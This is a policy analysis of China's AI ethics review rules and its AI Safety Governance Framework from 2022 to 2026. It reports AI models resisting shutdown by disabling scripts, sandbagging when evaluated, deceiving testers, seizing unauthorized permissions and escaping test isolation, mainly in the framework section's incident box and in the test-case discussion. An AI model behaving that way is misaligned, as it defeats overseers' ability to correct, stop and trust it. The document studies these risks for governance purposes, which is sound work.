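The borrowed vocabulary of the 2021 paper also supports this explanation, and suggests that books had some influence before the meetings started. A change in official standards supports the explanation too. In October 2023, TC260 published a draft security standard for generative AI that dealt with political content, discrimination and privacy. The 2024 requirements that Wasil and Durgin quote also call for caution with models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. Scientists were discussing similar concerns at IDAIS. The timing doesn't prove that the scientists persuaded anyone at TC260, but nothing in it suggests that the ethics committee caused the change.

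However, contact among scientists can't explain why the leadership listened. Chinese academics bring home plenty of foreign ideas that the Party ignores or rejects. Singer and colleagues partly concede this when they write that ideas about safety can cross borders if they complement national interests, since those interests would then be much of the explanation. Lists of signatories can also make a small group look like a movement, because organizers invite people who already worry about extreme risk. Wasil and Durgin searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risks and did not try to measure how common such statements were. They describe the Chinese scholars concerned about existential risk as an influential minority.

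This contact was partly connected to the ethics work. Zeng had been working with researchers in Cambridge on cooperation in AI ethics since at least 2019, so for him, at least, ethics was one channel for scientific contact.

### Or did Beijing want a seat at the table?

The other explanation is diplomatic. Sheehan points out that the Bletchley Declaration imposed no new requirements on its signatories, and that Chinese officials had often worried about being shut out of international rule-making. Signing was an easy way to stay involved, whether or not China's leaders shared the concerns in the text. Singer and colleagues similarly think the government backed CnAISDA, China's later counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions.

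Chinese speakers sometimes said that they wanted more influence over AI governance. In the speech where he warned about loss of control, Robin Li argued that a country has to get to the card table before it can have a say in the rules. At Bletchley, Wu called for developing countries to have more of a voice in AI governance. This interest in influence is also a reason for caution about MIRI's memo, which collects official statements as signs that China wants to coordinate on AI. Many of those statements come from speeches at the United Nations, Davos and other international events, where a government seeking influence would be expected to sound cooperative.

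Diplomacy explains the timing of the government's moves quite well. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before Bletchley, so China arrived with its own program. But diplomacy can't explain why Gao Wen, Huang and Fang were writing about uncontrollable AI in 2020 and 2021, when there was no summit to attend. It also fits poorly with Logogram's finding that most of the warnings it studied were in Chinese and on local platforms, often in speeches to entirely Chinese audiences and with no promotion abroad.

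The leadership's July 2024 call for a system to supervise AI *anquan* is also harder to explain as diplomacy, because it appeared in a plan for domestic policy. A senior official in Jiangsu province later wrote a commentary in People's Daily urging research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large general-purpose models controllable. The commentary shows that the idea had reached officials outside Beijing's circle of experts, but not that the Politburo had adopted it.

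The two explanations work better together, because the scientists' influence can explain where the ideas came from and diplomacy can explain why the government found them useful in late 2023. Neither explains the words Chinese officials chose. The scientists had been talking about extinction, red lines and intelligence explosions, but at Bletchley, Wu cited Xi's new initiative and said that AI must remain under human control, a phrase the expert committee had used in 2021.

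## China's ethics review rules for AI research, 2022 to 2026

Less than a month before the Bletchley summit, MOST and nine other Chinese bodies published rules that let a committee reject or halt a research project on ethical grounds. In April 2026, MIIT and nine other agencies issued a version specific to AI. On paper, this power is the strongest measure to come out of the ethics work, because it applies before a project starts. A committee could use it to stop a company from training a model capable of catastrophic harm. But the rules don't require committees to check for such capabilities, and the criteria for a second review by outside experts mostly concern other dangers.

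### How the principles became a procedure

The system starts with the *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2022), which the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued that March. The opinions cover all of science and require institutions working in fields such as medicine, the life sciences and AI to set up ethics committees. They also put a National Science and Technology Ethics Commission in charge of coordination, with MOST as its secretariat. The commission is separate from the expert committee on AI governance.

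Two passages in the opinions are relevant to frontier risk: researchers should prevent the misuse of their results, and nobody may carry out research that endangers public or biological security. The drafters were probably thinking more about laboratories than AI. When Xinhua reported in November 2026 on a new ethics society that the opinions had called for, its list of ethical challenges began with China's gene-edited babies, followed by the risks of controlling AI.

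"Agile governance", the eighth of the expert committee's 2019 AI ethics principles, carried over into the opinions as one of five general requirements for all of science. Committee member Zeng Yi welcomed the opinions and, in *Deep Coordination among Development, Ethics, and Governance of Science and Technology* (2022), called their implementation crucial to the kind of science China would have. His support doesn't show that he helped write them.

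The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), in force since December 1, 2023, then set out the details. Much of the procedure looks like ethics review for medical research. For instance, applicants submit consent forms and explain where they got biological samples and laboratory animals. An appendix lists seven kinds of research that need a second review by outside experts. Four are biological or medical, such as altering human germ cells, and the other three mostly concern AI.

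AI ethics supplied some of what reviewers check, though not the review procedure. The clearest local example is a review guide that Chongqing's science and technology bureau issued in December 2024. The guide cites the 2021 norms as one of its bases and brings the management, development, supply and use of AI under ethics review. The norms cover the same four activities, so a voluntary code helped define which projects need approval in Chongqing.

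### The 2026 procedure

The AI rules have 37 articles and took effect as soon as MIIT released them in early April. Digital Policy Alert's *China*, an entry in a database of technology rules, dates their adoption to March 20. *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, from the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, includes an unofficial translation. The introduction is less reliable than the translation. For example, according to the introduction, companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, but none of the articles requires this.

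Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies that work on AI must set up an ethics committee. The draft had required this only "where conditions permit", and Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* notes that the final version drops the phrase. A company may still be able to avoid the requirement, because the provision refers back to the 2023 measures, which make committees compulsory for AI institutions whose research involves ethically sensitive areas. The company could argue that its research doesn't. An institution without a suitable committee can hire a service center, a new kind of review body that local governments may set up.

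The person in charge of a project applies to the committee. The application describes the algorithms, data, testing methods and expected uses, and includes an assessment of ethical risks with plans for monitoring them and responding to emergencies. The applicant also signs a promise to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity.

The committee then chooses a track. If the risks are no greater than those of daily life, or the project is a small change to one it has already approved, two members can handle the review. Otherwise at least five members have to meet. (The committee itself needs at least seven, under the 2023 measures.) Outside specialists can give advice but can't vote. The reviewers focus on six criteria:

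- **Human well-being:** whether the project has scientific and social value, and whether its risks are reasonable given its benefits
- **Fairness:** whether the developers chose training data sensibly and took steps against bias and exploitation by algorithms
- **Controllability and trustworthiness:** whether the system holds up in open environments and extreme situations, whether users can control and intervene in it, and whether there are monitoring and emergency plans
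- **Transparency:** whether the developers disclose the system's purpose, logic and potential risks, and try to make it explainable
- **Accountability:** whether logs make each stage traceable and the staff are qualified
- **Privacy:** whether the project protects personal data well enough

Five of these closely match basic requirements in the 2021 norms. The sixth, transparency, replaces the norms' requirement to learn about AI ethics. The ethics work has clearly shaped the form of review. But under the norms, *humans* should always be in control of AI, whereas reviewers in 2026 check whether *users* can control a system, which is easier to check but much narrower.

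The committee has 30 days to approve the project, approve it with changes or reject it, though it can take longer in complex cases. An applicant who disagrees has three working days to appeal. After approval, the committee generally checks on the project at least every 12 months and can suspend or end it. The project leader must promptly report any change in the ethical risks.

Three kinds of projects need a second review, which the rules call expert re-examination:

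1. systems that integrate humans and machines and strongly affect people's behavior, emotions or health
2. models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilize society
3. highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings that involve safety or health risks

For these projects, a provincial authority or a ministry organizes an additional panel after the institution's own committee has given its approval. The panel has 30 days for its review. Under the 2023 measures, it judges whether the committee's opinion was lawful and reasonable, and two-thirds of its members must agree. Its role is therefore closer to reviewing a decision than to testing the technology. These projects generally have follow-up checks at least every six months.

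The rules also include an emergency track, which speeds up approval of research urgently needed in a public emergency. Review normally takes 72 hours in total, and for projects on the list, the part before the expert panel should take 36 hours. The track is not meant for responding to an AI system that has gone wrong.

Finally, Article 26 exempts projects from the expert panel if they already have to go through registration, filing or approval under the rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes or generative AI, and if those processes cover ethical requirements. MIIT's science and technology department, explaining the measures in *China Electronics News* in April 2026, presents the exemption as a way to reduce the burden on companies. The 2023 measures had a similar exemption, but the only example they gave was administrative approval, which is usually stricter than filing or registration.

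### A test case

Suppose a Chinese company plans to train a general-purpose agent, a system that can carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, and sell it for office work and programming. The model will probably also be good at breaking into networks, and good enough at biology to help someone make a dangerous pathogen.

Article 2 covers this project because the rules apply to research and development that may pose ethical risks to life and health or to public order, among other things. A biological attack clearly threatens life and health, and a large cyberattack would threaten public order as well. However, "public order" may have had a more political meaning for the drafters. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation of the draft, describes the draft's aim as preventing technology that endangers lives or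 undermines the "Communist Party-led social order".

The company therefore needs approval before it trains the model, even if it never plans to release it. This is a strength of ethics review, because China's other AI rules mostly don't cover this stage of development. Those rules focus on companies that provide services and exempt research and the open-sourcing of models, according to a 2025 article in *Science* by Chinese legal and industry experts, summarized in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

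The first gap is in what the application for review must cover. The company has to assess the ethical risks of its technology's *expected* uses, which for an office assistant wouldn't include terrorism. A careful applicant would discuss misuse anyway, but the form would be complete without it. The company also has to describe its testing methods, but it doesn't have to run any particular test, such as measuring how much the model helps a novice with laboratory work.

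The controllability criterion is more useful against loss of control than against misuse. An agent that ignored its user's instructions to stop should fail it, but reviewers don't have to ask whether the agent might behave well only during tests, copy itself to another server or resist being shut down. User control can be the wrong thing to check for misuse, because the attacker is a user, and an agent that does whatever it's told would easily pass that check. Reviewers could still ask whether the model's safeguards survive attempts to get around them, since the criterion also covers "interfering factors".

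The best basis for stopping the project is the first criterion, whether the risks are reasonable given the benefits. A committee that knew about the model's abilities could reject the project on those grounds and cite the 2022 ban on research that endangers biological security. It would have to think of this itself, because none of the six criteria mentions misuse, weapons or cyberattacks.

The project might never reach an outside panel. Category 3 covers highly autonomous systems, but the Chinese text limits it to those 面向 ("aimed at" or "facing") risky settings, so it depends on a system's purpose, not its capabilities. An agent for running a chemical plant would qualify, but an office agent probably wouldn't, even if misusing it could do far more harm. The biological items on the 2023 list wouldn't send the project to a panel either, because they cover a laboratory that synthesizes a new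 species but not a model that could explain how to do it.

Category 2 is the most likely to bring the agent under expert review, since a model that writes well can produce persuasive political posts in bulk. But it is uncertain whether the category would apply. In 2025 the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), a think tank under MIIT, consulted more than ten companies, including Huawei and Tencent. Its *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* (2025), roughly "Research on the ethical risks and governance of AI", reports that companies wanted a clearer definition of the ability to influence opinion and mobilize society. The agent might therefore get an expert review because it can produce propaganda, and the experts might ask about pathogens only by chance.

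Under Article 26, the company can skip the panel if officials decide that filing its agent with the CAC covers ethics. It may have to file before offering the agent to the public. It isn't clear which officials would make that decision. A panel would normally review the project as a plan, but filing concerns a service that is about to launch, so the outside check could come after training instead of before it.

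This exemption could affect many projects. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 generative AI services had completed national filing by the end of 2025, though many may not have needed a panel even without the exemption. How much the exemption matters for frontier risk depends on what the CAC checks. Its chatbot audits have focused on politically sensitive answers, but that may be changing. According to a September 2026 headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, China's AI regulator flagged the risks of loss of control and of AI in biology.

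I expect the system to identify this agent as an AI project but miss its potential to cause a catastrophe, unless someone on the company's own committee was already worried about that kind of risk.

### From MOST to MIIT

In 2023, the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) led the ten bodies that issued the ethics review rules, published the list of projects that needed a second review, and had the sole right to interpret the rules. Under the 2026 measures, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) leads on AI ethics and interprets the rules together with other departments. MIIT and MOST jointly publish the list of AI projects that need a second review. MOST still coordinates science ethics as a whole and runs the national registration platform.

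The other issuing agencies changed too. *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists all ten agencies that issued the 2026 rules. Compared with 2023, the list adds the economic planning agency, the central bank and the CAC, and drops two national academies and the science and technology committee of the Central Military Commission. Ethics review of AI has moved from the bodies that run research toward those that manage the economy and regulate products.

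MOST's changed role after the 2023 reorganization probably explains part of this. MIIT also had more of the necessary institutions. A plan for the ministry's AI standards committee puts science ethics within the committee's scope and makes CAICT, the MIIT academy that had been certifying AI systems since 2021, its secretariat. Concordia AI reports that CAICT and the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) plan to write standards for ethics committees, service centers and risk assessment. CAICT is also considering opening a service center, in which case it would be helping to write the standards for its own center.

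One advantage of the move for frontier risk is that CAICT knows how to test AI systems, which an ordinary ethics committee doesn't. A disadvantage is that MIIT's job is to develop industry, and the word "services" in the title of the measures reflects this. One chapter is about helping companies through training, shared tools and support for small firms. When MIIT's science and technology department explained why the measures were necessary, its examples of ethical risk were deepfakes and discrimination by algorithms.

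### What the Cybersecurity Law adds

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, puts AI ethics into a national law. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, the new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, data and computing power. It also commits the state to improving ethical norms for AI and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and *anquan* supervision.

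Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law gives these tasks to the government. Concordia AI points out that the article is in the law's chapter on support and promotion and creates no binding obligations for AI developers. It also doesn't specify which risks officials should assess. It gives ministries a legal basis for writing more rules, and SESEC sees the 2026 measures as the kind of specific mechanism the article called for. However, the measures don't list the Cybersecurity Law among the documents they are based on.

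The measures have no fines of their own, and their article on penalties refers to the Cybersecurity Law, two data laws and the law on scientific progress. The amendment to the Cybersecurity Law raised some fines considerably. Library of Congress' *China* (2026) gives a new maximum of 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, for operators of critical infrastructure whose failure to protect a network has especially grave consequences. A company that trained a dangerous model without ethics approval wouldn't obviously have broken that rule.

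The 2022 opinions list other punishments, such as stopping the project, recovering its funding and temporarily banning the people responsible from government-funded research. These could end a professor's career but, apart from the order to stop, are less of a threat to a private company that pays for its own research.

### Signs of use

The best figures on ethics committees predate the AI measures. Xia, Wang and Ge (2026) surveyed 313 institutions between May and July 2024 for *创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设*, a paper on institutions' capacity to govern science ethics. All the hospitals and 86.9% of the universities had an ethics committee, but only 17 of the 89 companies did. Of those 17 committees, 13 had fewer than the required seven members.

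The sample consisted of institutions that had received national grants for biomedical and health research, so it is weak evidence about the leading AI developers. Large technology companies may well have done better, since several had ethics committees years earlier. But biomedical companies have dealt with ethics review for much longer than most software companies, and few of them met the standard half a year after the 2023 measures took effect, so ordinary AI companies probably hadn't met it either.

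MIIT seems to have known that the ethics review system needed work. In May 2026 it announced a pilot program, which SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* describes. Provinces nominated one or two cities each to try out the rules from June 1 to November 30. The cities were to help set up committees and service centers, and provincial authorities were to hold at least three expert reviews of high-risk projects. MIIT also wanted more than five new standards and a database of cases. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) names discrimination and emotional dependence on AI as the risks that prompted the program.

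The pilot had just ended in early December 2026, and its results don't seem to be public yet. The target of three expert reviews in six months suggests MIIT was still learning how to run them rather than expecting to screen every advanced model.

It is even harder to find out whether committees have rejected any projects. Institutions must register their committees on MOST's platform and submit annual reports. They must also register listed projects within 30 days of approval, but this requirement doesn't cover rejected projects. Neither set of measures requires anyone to publish decisions, so outsiders may not know whether a committee has ever stopped a dangerous project.

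Other institutions have formed around the review system. Xinhua reports that the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences unveiled an academic ethics review committee in July 2026, along with rules on using AI in research. The China Society for Science and Technology Ethics followed on November 27, more than four years after the 2022 opinions had called for it. These developments show that officials still take ethics review seriously, but they aren't evidence that anyone is applying it to frontier risk.

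### Could it be extended to frontier risk?

Covering frontier AI risks would require only small legal changes. MIIT and MOST can update the list of projects that need expert re-examination at any time, and the pilot reviews were supposed to help them do so. They could add a fourth category for models above a certain level of biological or cyber capability, or for agents that can act for long periods without supervision, and exclude it from Article 26. The power to reject, suspend and end projects already exists, and it covers models that a company uses only internally.

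The idea would be familiar to MIIT's own advisers. CCID's 2025 study lists loss of control as one of five types of ethical risk from AI, and defines it as AI whose behavior and effects go beyond what humans anticipated, understand and can control. The category includes people becoming too dependent on AI as well as people losing the ability to control it. Zeng's 2021 survey also treated loss of control as an ethical issue, so this classification had lasted, or reappeared, in a think tank close to the ministry now in charge.

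In July 2026, a group of ethicists led by Yang Qingfeng at Fudan University also published a report on changing risks and ethical responses in the age of superintelligence. One of the experts it credits works at CESI, which is helping to write the standards for ethics review. The connection is weak, but it could plausibly lead to questions about superintelligence being added to ethics review forms.

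The main objection is that ethics review is the wrong tool. It works well in medicine because researchers can describe an experiment in advance and a committee can judge the plan. Nobody knows exactly what a large model will be able to do until it has been trained, so the most important evidence doesn't exist when the committee votes. A check every six or twelve months is also slow for a model that may be obsolete by then. Suspending a project achieves very little once a company has published the model's weights, the files needed to run it.

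A committee could partly address this by approving training on the condition that the company tests the model before using or releasing it. The measures allow approval with changes and follow-up reviews, so this wouldn't need a new law, but it would need agreed tests, a result at which the company has to stop, and reviewers who understand both. At the new ethics society's first conference, the policy scholar Jiang Xiaojuan said that people largely agree on science ethics but do too little about it, because the principles lack concrete measures. Science and Technology Daily reports that Jiang wanted the government itself to control the most important prohibitions.

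Independence is harder to fix because the committee belongs to the company whose project it reviews. The 2023 measures require institutions to include some outside members and let the committee work independently, but a committee would still find it hard to reject a model on which its employer's future depends. The expert panel is supposed to correct for this, so it matters that a dangerous general-purpose model may never reach one. CCID, a think tank under MIIT, listed formalistic ethics review among the causes of loss-of-control risk a year before MIIT expanded the system.

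The objection is stronger against the current rules than against a revised version. Under the current rules, a company can follow every step correctly without considering whether its model could help kill large numbers of people. If the rules added a capability-based category and compulsory tests, and removed the exemption through filing, ethics review could be a useful check before training, which China's other AI rules largely lack.

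## The AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026

A Chinese ethics committee can approve an AI model without asking whether the model could help someone build a weapon or could escape human control. Cybersecurity officials cover both dangers in a separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which dates from September 2024 and which the standards committee TC260 has updated every September since. The framework isn't binding, but it is China's closest thing to an official list of AI's dangers.

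### The July 2024 Party decision

In July 2024, two months before the framework's first version came out, the Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*. The call gave the subject political backing, and came at the Third Plenum, which set out several years of reforms. The clause appears in the passage on public safety, after food and drug safety, and in the same sentence as a call to strengthen cybersecurity. The leadership therefore placed AI among dangers that can hurt large numbers of people, and close to the work of the cybersecurity agencies. The clause doesn't name an agency or a specific risk.

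TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) states that its purpose is to carry out Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, and it doesn't mention the plenum. The committee sorted 26 risks and matched each to countermeasures, work that probably took longer than the roughly seven weeks between the plenum and the framework's release on September 9. The plenum probably didn't prompt the framework, though it may have made it easier to approve.

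Later official texts also treat AI as a possible cause of public emergencies. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, point to the national emergency plan of February 2025, which listed AI *anquan* incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later, Xi told the Politburo that China needed technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks. However, their threshold for a catastrophe is fairly low, at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, and the plan's list also includes network data security. These texts are good evidence that officials expect AI emergencies, but weaker evidence that they had loss of control in mind.

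### What changed between versions

All three versions came out during China's annual cybersecurity week, under the CAC's guidance. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists a third class of risk and a system for grading risks as the main changes in the 2025 version. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) analyzes that version in more detail. The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), covers agents much more extensively.

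The table uses the wording of 1.0 and 3.0 themselves. Its entries for 2.0 rely on SESEC, Sheehan and Singer, and The Straits Times.

| | 1.0 (September 9, 2024) | 2.0 (September 15, 2025) | 3.0 (September 14, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes of risk | Inherent risks of the technology and risks in its application | Adds derivative risks, meaning wider effects on society and the environment | Same three classes |
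| Loss of control | Future AI may acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control | Adds a sudden leap in intelligence, and a principle of preventing loss of control | Adds recursive self-improvement, and models that deceive evaluators or refuse instructions |
| Misuse for weapons | AI could help non-experts make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles | Adds that terrorists could get this knowledge from AI systems that look up outside documents | New emphasis on cyber weapons that act on their own |
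| Open models | Flaws in a base model can spread to products built on it | Criminals could use open models to train "malicious models" | Users can remove an open model's safeguards, and developers can't repair every copy |
| Grading | Proposes grading AI systems and registering those above a capability threshold | Five levels of risk, based on setting, intelligence and scale | Same three factors, with measures matched to the level of risk |
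| Agents | No separate treatment | Less attention than in 3.0 | A separate group of risks and a long appendix |
| Ethics | One of four groups of application risks | Among the derivative risks, plus an appendix on trustworthy AI | Effects on ethical norms among the derivative risks; appendix kept |

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says the first version of the framework also had a class for derivative risks, but that version, from 2024, has only two classes of risk.

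### Loss of control, from ethics to engineering

Loss of control is the last of the 26 risks in version 1.0. TC260 listed it under "ethical risks", together with discrimination and AI's effects on how people think about work, having children and education. The official English version says there "is a risk" that AI will copy itself and try to seize control. The Straits Times worded this more cautiously, reporting that such behavior "could not be ruled out".

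This resembles how the ethics institutions had handled loss of control. Zeng Yi's survey on strong AI also put it under ethics, as did the MIIT think tank CCID in 2025. TC260 may have adopted this classification from the ethics work, or it may have used it because such a speculative danger didn't fit under data or software.

The countermeasures for loss of control in version 1.0 were weak. A table at the end lists only one technical measure for it, efficient emergency controls for AI systems in key sectors such as government and critical infrastructure. Because the measure depends on where a system is used rather than what it can do, it would not obviously cover an experimental model that copied itself out of a laboratory. The instruction to keep AI under human control is similarly limited, since it is addressed to users in key sectors. Developers are told to conduct ethics reviews and come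 up with "reliable alignment algorithms", which is reasonable, but nobody yet knows how to create such algorithms for very capable systems.

In 2026 TC260 still mentioned AI escaping human control among the derivative risks, after effects on society, ecology, culture and ethical norms. But it now also described much of the relevant behavior as a fault in models, listing it with made-up answers and attacks through malicious instructions. It said that to complete a task, a model may take permissions and outside resources without authorization, deceive the people testing it, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's orders.

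A box in the text gives examples from industry reports. Some models reportedly kept working after a shutdown command by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Others detected that they were being evaluated and deliberately did worse. Still others broke out of isolation to improve their test scores and got into real outside systems. The box doesn't name any models, but The Straits Times describes two incidents from that summer that would fit. In July, escaped OpenAI agents carried out an intrusion that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face later analyzed. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

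Classifying loss of control as a model fault, rather than an ethical risk, makes it easier to act on. It was previously treated as a forecast about future AI, but now testers can look for it and engineers can try to prevent it with permissions, isolation and monitoring, which are ordinary cybersecurity tools. The change does not seem to depend on the ethics work. It looks more like a response to incidents, most of them probably at foreign companies.

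But cybersecurity tools don't cover the whole problem. They work best when a system does something its operators have forbidden. A company might instead knowingly let its models design their successors and find too late that it can't control the result. The preface raises this possibility, saying that AI already shows a "self-accelerating trend" (自加速态势) of recursive self-improvement and that whether its speed and direction will go beyond what people can foresee and control "requires attention and vigilance". This is unusually direct for a standards committee, but the preface doesn't specify when anyone should stop.

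### Weapons and open models

Version 1.0 already warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill needed to design, make and use chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Version 2.0 added warnings about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of such weapons, and about extremists getting that knowledge through systems that search outside documents before answering. Sheehan and Singer present these weapons as one of the areas where 2.0 went significantly further, but the countermeasure they quote from it, keeping sensitive data on weapons out of training, was also in 1.0 in nearly the same words.

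TC260 included catastrophic misuse from the start and classed it as a "real-world" risk, alongside ordinary crime, rather than an ethical one. In version 1.0, it also advised companies to remove features that people might abuse and to trace the end use of AI systems, to prevent the manufacture of weapons of mass destruction. Tracing is feasible when a company runs the model on its own servers but much harder once anyone can download it.

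This is awkward for China, whose companies release many of the world's leading open models. In 1.0, TC260 recommended open-source AI as a way to make supply chains more secure, and the only risk it mentioned was that flaws in a base model could spread to products built on it. Sheehan and Singer call 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open models, but they find its remedy unsatisfying because it is mostly a more careful assessment of how flaws spread.

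The 2026 version is more specific about why open models are hard to govern. Users can remove, weaken or bypass their safeguards, and developers can't send a fix to every copy. In the same paragraph, TC260 also criticizes closed models for safety rules that are opaque, hard for outsiders to audit and impossible for users to adjust. These complaints are fair, and they also favor the open approach of many Chinese companies. For catastrophic misuse, though, removable safeguards are the more serious problem, because an opaque safeguard can still stop someone from getting help with a pathogen.

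### Grading the risks

Version 2.0 introduced five risk levels, from low to "extremely serious". Assessors are supposed to consider where people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely it is deployed. In principle, this suits frontier risk better than the ethics review rules do, because a very capable office assistant would score high on intelligence even though nobody meant it for a risky setting.

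The other two factors could lower a powerful model's rating. A company may let only its own researchers use its most powerful model, which would then score low on scale and perhaps on setting. The overall rating would depend largely on how an assessor combines the factors. The proposal in 1.0 to register systems whose computing and reasoning capacity passes "a certain threshold" would have covered such a model more reliably, but TC260 didn't give a number for the threshold.

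Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organizations to help draft a formal standard on grading. Sheehan and Singer find the system rather high-level and bureaucratic, and note that regulators in each sector are supposed to adapt it. A bank or health regulator could reasonably do this for its own field, but it is less clear who would grade a general-purpose model that could cause a disaster in any sector.

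### What came from the ethics texts

The appendix on trustworthy AI, new in 2.0, most resembles the expert committee's work. According to Sheehan and Singer, its list begins with loss of control and calls for "a human control system" at critical stages so that people keep the final decision. TC260 gave control a much higher priority than it had in earlier documents, where controllability came fifth of eight principles in 2019 and fourth of six basic requirements in 2021, after human well-being, fairness and privacy.

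Version 2.0 also suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. At least on paper, these supply a technical means of halting a system, which the 2021 norms left out. They would do little against a system that can disable them, as some models in the 2026 box reportedly did. The sentence on final decisions covers human authority over the system but not the individual's right to refuse it, which the 2021 norms included.

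The appendix's name is weak evidence that TC260 borrowed from the ethics committee. "Trustworthy" appears in the 2021 norms, but CAICT was already using the term for its own program that year. China Daily also quotes an expert named Hong, who described trustworthy AI and "AI for good" as international "consensus concepts" and said 2.0 was a response to them.

The match is much closer in 3.0, whose fifth principle, on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, ends with the committee's 2021 sentence on human control, character for character. But the words before it closely follow those leading up to the same sentence in Xi's July 2026 speech. TC260 almost certainly took the wording from the speech and had no need to consult the ethics norms. The ethics work influenced the framework here only because Xi had already adopted its language.

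Versions 1.0 and 3.0 of the framework both use "agile governance", another of the committee's phrases, in a heading. The phrase had already spread to the Party's 2022 opinions on science ethics, and Zhang and colleagues quote it from a 2025 white paper on national security, so its use in the framework is weak evidence of borrowing from the committee.

Ethics review has a minor place in the framework. Version 1.0 calls for better ethics review standards at the end of a paragraph that also covers copyright and training data. Going by its contents page, the Chinese text of version 3.0 has about nine pages in the appendix on managing agents and two in the one on trustworthy AI, which gives a rough idea of the current priorities.

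### Who drafted it

The organizations that led the drafting belong to the cybersecurity system. China's computer emergency response center organized the work on version 2.0, according to the CAC announcement translated by Geopolitechs. For version 3.0, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own center for data and technology. None of the expert committee's seven original members worked for any of these bodies in 2019.

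TC260 also consulted more widely. Sheehan and Singer report that the acknowledgments in 2.0 include leading laboratories, universities and companies, but they name only Alibaba and Huawei. Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Shanghai AI Laboratory would be natural choices, and all have links to former committee members. Even if they took part, each has so many AI researchers that its inclusion would be weak evidence that its ethicists were involved. Knowing which individuals worked on the loss-of-control passages would be more useful.

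### Do "safety" and *anquan* mean the same thing?

Sheehan and Singer read the framework as a sign that China's AI policy community is trying to address large-scale risks early. They cite Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who wrote that version 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy considerations. They also argue that the framework is mainly for a Chinese audience. TC260 publishes an official English translation, but it released version 2.0 at a domestic event, a week before a United Nations meeting where China promoted a different AI initiative. If they are right, the framework's warnings are unlikely to be meant only as diplomacy.

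Shortly before version 2.0 came out, China Media Project argued that Chinese officials and Western AI developers mean quite different things by safety. Its main evidence is a 2025 national standard for generative AI. Under the standard, companies must test their models with at least 2,000 questions, updated monthly, and violations of "core socialist values" come first among the 31 risks. Sample questions connected with the standard treat human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power. When China Media Project asked three Chinese chatbots about exchange programs to preserve Uyghur culture, two recommended none and praised the government's efforts instead.

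The risks listed in the framework support this. In 1.0, TC260 lists threats to "ideological security" and the use of AI in "cognitive warfare". Both 1.0 and 3.0 include foreign export controls on chips and software as an AI *anquan* risk, which Western safety researchers would be unlikely to list.

Counting references to loss of control (失控) is also a poor way to settle the question. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) finds no established definition of the term in Chinese writing on AI. It can mean that a machine isn't working as intended or that people have lost the ability to manage it. TC260 also uses the term loosely, applying it in version 1.0 of the framework both to a system that fails because of an outside attack and to an AI that seizes power. In version 2.0, TC260 also applies it to the spread of knowledge about weapons.

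China Media Project is right that *anquan* includes political control, but the framework shows that it now includes frontier risk as well. Some passages, such as the one about a model that disables its shutdown script, can't plausibly be about censorship. The Straits Times reports that an expert commentary on the CAC's website connected the 2025 principle on loss of control with threats to human survival. In version 1.0, the risks that called for timely action were those to national security, the public interest and individual rights. By version 3.0, TC260 had added risks to human survival and development, and called for research on common rules for catastrophic AI risks.

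The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because they mostly examine different documents. China Media Project examined a standard that companies must meet before launching a product, while Sheehan and Singer examined guidance. Sheehan and Singer themselves write that political content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules and that this is unlikely to change. Zhang and colleagues find that current measures mainly target harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes. Chinese and Western lists of AI's dangers have become more alike, but the rules China enforces have changed much less.

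China Media Project also raises a deeper objection that listing more shared risks wouldn't resolve. Some Western researchers consider it a catastrophic risk that AI could help authoritarian governments manipulate information and shape public opinion. On that view, the Party's control over AI is itself part of the danger. In version 1.0, TC260 wrote that companies should prevent the abuse of systems that profile people's thinking, but it didn't list the risk of a government using AI to control its own public. Countries could still cooperate on pathogens or runaway agents despite this disagreement, but they would have more trouble agreeing on who should have the power to switch an AI system off.

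### Force, and the guidelines on agents

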